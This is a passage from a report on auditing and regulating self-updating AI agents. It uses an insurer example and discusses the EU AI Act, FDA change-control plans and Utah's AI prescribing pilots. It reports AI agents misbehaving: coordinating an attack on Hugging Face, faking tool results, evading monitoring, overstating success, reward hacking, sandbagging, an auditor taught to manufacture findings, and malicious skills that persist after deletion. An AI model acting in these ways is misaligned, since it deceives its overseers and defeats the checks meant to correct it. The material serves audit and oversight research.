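A search for the word "refund" would miss the script because it only scores messages. The script may also be worth keeping, since the insurer could use it to transfer upset customers to a person. The auditor therefore has to examine each derived item instead of deleting them all.

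The links also narrow the search for other wrong payments. Upset customers make 100 claims a month, so the auditor needs to check about 400 from the four months after 18 June. At five minutes each, that takes a handler 33 hours. Without the links, the handler might have to check all roughly 14,000 claims from that period, which would take nearly 1,200 hours. If 30 payments a month were wrong, as in the earlier example, the insurer has paid out $360,000 that it did not owe.

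Someone then has to decide whether to ask those customers for the money back. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information but do not guarantee that anyone acts on it.

### Repairing what came from a bad rule

Deleting the refund note would leave the mandatory step in place. Chen and colleagues describe two experiments that show how such copies can persist. In one, researchers planted eight malicious skills, and agents working on programming tasks wrote 31 to 64 new skills, depending on the model, that reproduced the malicious pattern. In the other, 80% of attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the researchers deleted the record behind it. Both experiments involved deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an honest mistake spreads.

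Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the suspect items and saving the links between them before deleting anything, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence. The repair report should list what the insurer checked, what it removed and what it could not reach. For example, if a supplier had already trained a model on the June conversations, deleting the insurer's notes would not change that model. The insurer can claim to have repaired only the derived items that someone found and tested.

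Evidence that such repairs work is sparse. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of studies, mostly benchmarks and defences. Ten directly test whether unsafe behaviour appears. None directly tests rollback or verifies deletion, although two partly cover rollback and two partly cover deletion. None tests whether a user can challenge what a system has stored about a case. The comparison covers selected studies, and a missing test does not prove that a system can't be repaired.

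There is also little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Suppose the insurer removes the note, the mandatory step and the template, and a test that evening finds no wrong payments. The five-star ratings from June are still in memory, and two weeks later the intake agent could use them to write much the same note.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose letting the system learn for a set number of further updates and then repeating the same tests. If the fault returns, the report should distinguish a failure that can be traced through the links to the old rule from a similar failure of unknown origin. They also propose comparing the system's decisions on a fixed set of cases with those of the original version. If 6 of 50 decisions differ, 12% have changed, but someone still has to judge whether the new ones are better.

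### The session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic built part of such a record into Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. The first design kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, an isolated environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. The current design keeps the log outside the harness and makes it append-only, so software can add entries but not rewrite earlier ones.

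The harness adds each event to the log with a command called emitEvent. If the harness crashes, the wake command starts a new one, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Another command, getEvents, returns any stretch of the log, so an agent can reread what led up to an action. An auditor with access to the log could do the same.

The log is less reliable as a record of what the model read, because the harness can reorganise or shorten events before passing them to the model. Anthropic guarantees only that the original events remain available. To reconstruct the model's input, an auditor would also need the version of the harness that processed them.

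Anthropic's description of the service does not mention a record of harness versions, approvals or links between rules. The log covers one session at a time, but the refund note connects a conversation in May with a payment in June. A developer could probably record each update as an event, but would still have to design the links between sessions.

### METR's 1,300 transcripts

Even a good record can be too long for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three outside researchers examined the records during six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another research group.

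They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. They also had about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used, most of them fragments of some 6,000 files. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of model time, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. One analyst did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which Semafor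 points out was the message board where the agents were plotting.

METR could not rule out that its analysts had lied, particularly because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts. It found no specific case of lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers had an analysis agent trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely or certain author for six more. METR concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. In an earlier version of this check, the first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

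The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and filled in the times between them. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. This test is easier than the real problem because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

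The researchers read selected passages themselves, but found it hard to check the analysts' work because messages made little sense out of context. They think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

Agents had faked tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small test and easy to recognise. The first search for deception missed these cases, and a search designed to find tampering found at least 96. An append-only log would not solve this problem, because it would preserve the false results too. The insurer should therefore compare its log with records that the agents can't influence, such as its bank statements.

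METR has said that investigators need to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder. For self-updating agents, this would mean keeping old versions of their notes, tools and workflows too. Investigators would also have to match each action to the version of the agent that took it.

### How reliably AI can audit AI

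METR's analysts had an open-ended task, so their accuracy is hard to measure. Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on a narrower task in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used MALT, a collection of agent logs in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. Five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, read the logs, and the researchers compared the models' judgements with the labels.

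When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary by the news site OpenTools, gives about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. Researchers created most of the sandbagging artificially by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any logs, although a different prompt might have changed that.

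A 5% false alarm rate matters most when misbehaviour is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. Suppose the insurer's agents break a rule on 2% of its 800 weekly claims, or 16 claims. An auditor that catches 80% of these finds about 13, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 784, or about 39. Three-quarters of its warnings are false, and checking all 52 at ten minutes each takes almost nine hours a week.

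Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for situations where almost every case matters. The insurer could correct for the auditor's errors with a standard formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of bad cases caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.5% of claims, so the true rate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. This estimate depends on the auditor's error rates being accurate. If its false alarm rate on insurance claims were 6% instead of 5%, it would flag about 7.5%, and the same calculation would give 3.3%. Before relying on such estimates, the insurer would need to have a handler label a sample of its own claims.

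AI checkers can do much better when the task has clear boundaries. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on errors in policy research papers. The share of errors that the best models found rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. Codex 5.6 Sol achieved the top result in a test with one error at a time. The checkers also worked from a list of known kinds of error, and a research paper is far shorter than METR's transcripts.

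Training can improve auditors too, but a poor reward can teach them to exaggerate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Two simple scoring methods taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared pairs of investigations, and it needed practice on models without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low. The insurer could expect the same problem if it rewarded its auditor for every fault reported.

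The insurer can avoid some of these errors by giving its AI auditor less to judge. An ordinary program can follow the links from the June payment to the refund note and the mandatory step. The auditor then only has to read a few rules and answer a narrow question about each, such as whether the rule allows a payment before policy lookup.

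## What do regulators require of a system that changes after approval?

Regulators usually approve a product after someone has examined one version of it. If a regulator had approved the insurer's claims system on 1 June, the approved version would be about 1,200 updates out of date by October, although links between the updates could show an auditor how the system had changed.

Regulators can require fresh approval for every important change, which works for software that people revise a few times a year. They can also approve a defined range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combine these approaches, so planned changes can go ahead while important unplanned ones need new approval.

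### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, explains that the Act adjusts its requirements to the risk of each use, with stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must first complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against those rules. For many uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so "approval" can mean a company's own documented judgement.

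The Act's drafters expected some systems to keep changing. They wrote in their definition of an AI system, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alter its intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

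According to the text of the rule in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes that a system makes by learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in its technical documentation.

The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a policy lookup agent that turns its rule about deductibles into a script, but it fits less well with an agent that gives itself new goals, as Robol and Giorgini's prototype did, because a new goal can change the system's purpose.

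The exemption is hardest to use for the agents that would benefit from it most. For example, nobody could have listed the Yunjue system's tools beforehand. A provider could instead describe a category of tools, such as scripts that read a date from a document, and the tests that every tool in it must pass. But the Act does not specify how broad a category can be. With a category as broad as "anything that improves accuracy", an assessment would show almost nothing about what the system might become.

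Planned changes do not free a provider from the other rules for high-risk systems, which include:

- Logging (Article 12). The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify a substantial modification.
- Human oversight (Article 14). People must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
- Feedback loops (Article 15(4)). If a system keeps learning, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
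- Monitoring after release (Article 72). The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance to check that it still complies.

The insurer's refund note created something close to the feedback loop described in Article 15(4), because the note led to payments, and the payments led to ratings that reinforced the note. Monitoring under Article 72 would detect this only if it covered small payments as well as ratings.

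Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

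With some exceptions, a high-risk system released before the date set for it comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. This is a reasonable way to avoid reviewing old products when the software is ordinary, but someone would have to decide which of a self-updating agent's thousands of updates brought it under the law. It would also be hard to argue that an update was planned, because a system released early may never have had an assessment in which to record the plan.

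### The FDA's change control plan

Medical device manufacturers generally have to submit a new application to the FDA when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. They can seek early approval for some of those changes by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the device's application. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

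The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. In the copy of the earlier version on the website of Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, validating and implementing them.
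3. An assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might be to retrain the software on pictures from more kinds of camera. The protocol would specify where the pictures come from, which held-out pictures the company will use for testing and what score the new version must reach. The impact assessment would cover, for example, whether the retraining could make the software worse on pictures from the old cameras. The protocol works like the insurer's validation gate, except that a regulator reads the required score before the company knows the results.

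A plan can include updates that software makes automatically and updates that a person reviews and installs. Under the guidance, manufacturers should specify which kind they intend and whether every device will get the same change. The second point matters for self-updating agents because copies in two hospitals would learn from different patients and could soon behave so differently that a test of one would be weak evidence about the other.

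The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific enough to verify and validate. A company could probably write such a plan for retraining on new photographs, but it would have much more trouble writing one for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code.

### One script under both regimes

Neither regime would cover the insurer's claims system. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not the settlement of home insurance claims, and software for settling those claims is not a medical device. But suppose similar rules did apply, and the intake agent proposed its script for using a plumber's invoice to work out how long a leak lasted.

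| Question | Under rules like the EU AI Act's | Under rules like the FDA's |
|---|---|---|
| Did the insurer plan the change? | Yes, if its original assessment and technical documentation cover scripts that read dates from invoices | Yes, if its authorised plan lists such scripts |
| What does a planned script need? | It must stay within the changes that the insurer determined and assessed | It must pass the tests in the protocol |
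| When does an unplanned script need new approval? | When it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose | When it could significantly alter safety or effectiveness |

If the insurer had a good plan, it could start using the script as soon as the script passed the tests. Otherwise, it would probably need a new approval under either set of rules, because an error in the duration can make the system refuse a valid claim.

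An agent can also extend a planned script beyond what the plan covers. If the intake agent extended the script to estimate from photographs of the damage how long a leak had lasted, the tests on invoices would no longer be enough. The insurer would have to notice that the change went beyond the plan. The agent should not judge this alone, given how harmless the refund note looked.

### Rules for the organisation

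Insurers outside these regimes still have legal duties. Connecticut, for instance, requires insurers to have a written AI programme to prevent unfair claims settlement practices and inaccurate or arbitrary outcomes. They must also certify their use of AI every year, according to the *State AI Health Tracker*. These duties apply to the company rather than to a particular version of its software, so they still hold when the software changes. But with yearly certification, the software may go through thousands of updates between a fault and the next certificate.

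Singapore also puts the responsibility on organisations. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

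The insurer could apply the first part by keeping the $5,000 limit outside the agents' control, and the second by naming the manager responsible for changes to payment rules. Without a named manager, everyone involved can assume that someone else has checked the 40 proposals that arrive each day.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. A company can therefore choose how to control updates, but it can't blame the agent if its method fails. Regulators don't have to approve each version and may not have examined any of them.

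### Three proposals in the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were before the US Congress, and none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

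The proposals differ in how much they would require before release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

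The SAFE draft also comes closest to regulating self-improvement. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

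These proposals apply to companies that develop advanced models, so they would do little to regulate an insurer whose agents rewrite their own notes. Approving a model at release also doesn't account for what it can do in a later harness. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for instance, greatly raised one model's programming score by changing only the harness. To cover such gains, a regulator would need to test the model in strong harnesses and retest it as harnesses improved.

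### Oversight in stages: Utah's prescribing pilot

In autumn 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The system can select only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It does not treat severe acne.

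Doctors check less of the system's work as the pilot proceeds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the pilot's stages differently than the press account does.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology on Nolla's pilot | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on pilots of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| First | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription |
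| Second | The system prescribes on its own, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, in a stage covering 500 patients | Doctors review its decisions weekly |
| Third | A doctor reviews a weekly sample | Doctors review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

Under the state's rules, time alone doesn't move a company to the next stage. To leave the first stage, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a case it should have blocked or passed to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription.

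A system whose true agreement rate was 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance on 500. The later samples are much more likely to miss rare mistakes. If the system wrote five bad prescriptions in a month, a random 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one. The state also requires a review after any reported adverse event, but a patient or doctor has to notice the harm first.

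In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications, so a good record on one group no longer counts towards another. The insurer could likewise require separate evidence for burst pipes, slow leaks and storm damage before it reduced the handler's reviews.

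The pilots relax supervision but do not authorize a system to update itself. Each of Utah's agreements covers "one described product" and a defined set of tasks. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its written proposal, and allows amendments only with the written approval of the office's director. The stages also make sense only if the system stays much the same. If an agent rewrote its prescribing rules after the hundredth patient, the first 100 approvals would be evidence only about the earlier version.

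A self-updating version would need a way to return to closer supervision after a change. Utah already returns to full review after a severe event. It could do the same after any update that affected which treatment a patient received, but frequent updates would then keep doctors in full review permanently and remove most of the savings.

Utah's office says its agreements apply only to state rules, so they don't settle the federal questions either. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot started. If the FDA did treat it as a device, the company would need a change control plan or new applications for important updates.

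### Whether the required overseers can do the job

Rules that require human oversight depend on the overseer being able to catch mistakes. The Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. If they are right, a legal requirement for oversight could add a person to the approval process without making the system much safer.

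Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules exclude, for example, oversight by a clerk who has no power to reject an insurance claim. But an overseer who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong deductible at the end of a long day, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

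Utah's medical board was concerned that Doctronic's system would authorise refills on its own, according to a reply from the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). In its account of the pilots, the office acknowledges the board's concerns about supervision and calls the exchange a useful part of the arrangement. The office also has outside auditors test the systems' limits, so it doesn't rely only on the doctors who approve prescriptions.

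Utah's other response is to make someone responsible. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves. This gives the company and the doctor good reason to be careful, but a doctor responsible for thousands of prescriptions still has time to examine only some of them.

The 95% agreement rule is also weak because doctors who trust the system too much will agree with it more often. Suppose 10% of its recommendations are wrong, the doctors approve all the correct ones, and each doctor independently misses 80% of the errors. Both doctors then approve 64% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8), so they reject only 3.6% of all recommendations. The recorded agreement rate is 96.4%, so the system passes.

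Planted errors, like the invented claims in the handler's queue, would give a more direct measure. During the first stage, the state could plant wrong prescriptions for invented patients and count how many the doctors rejected.
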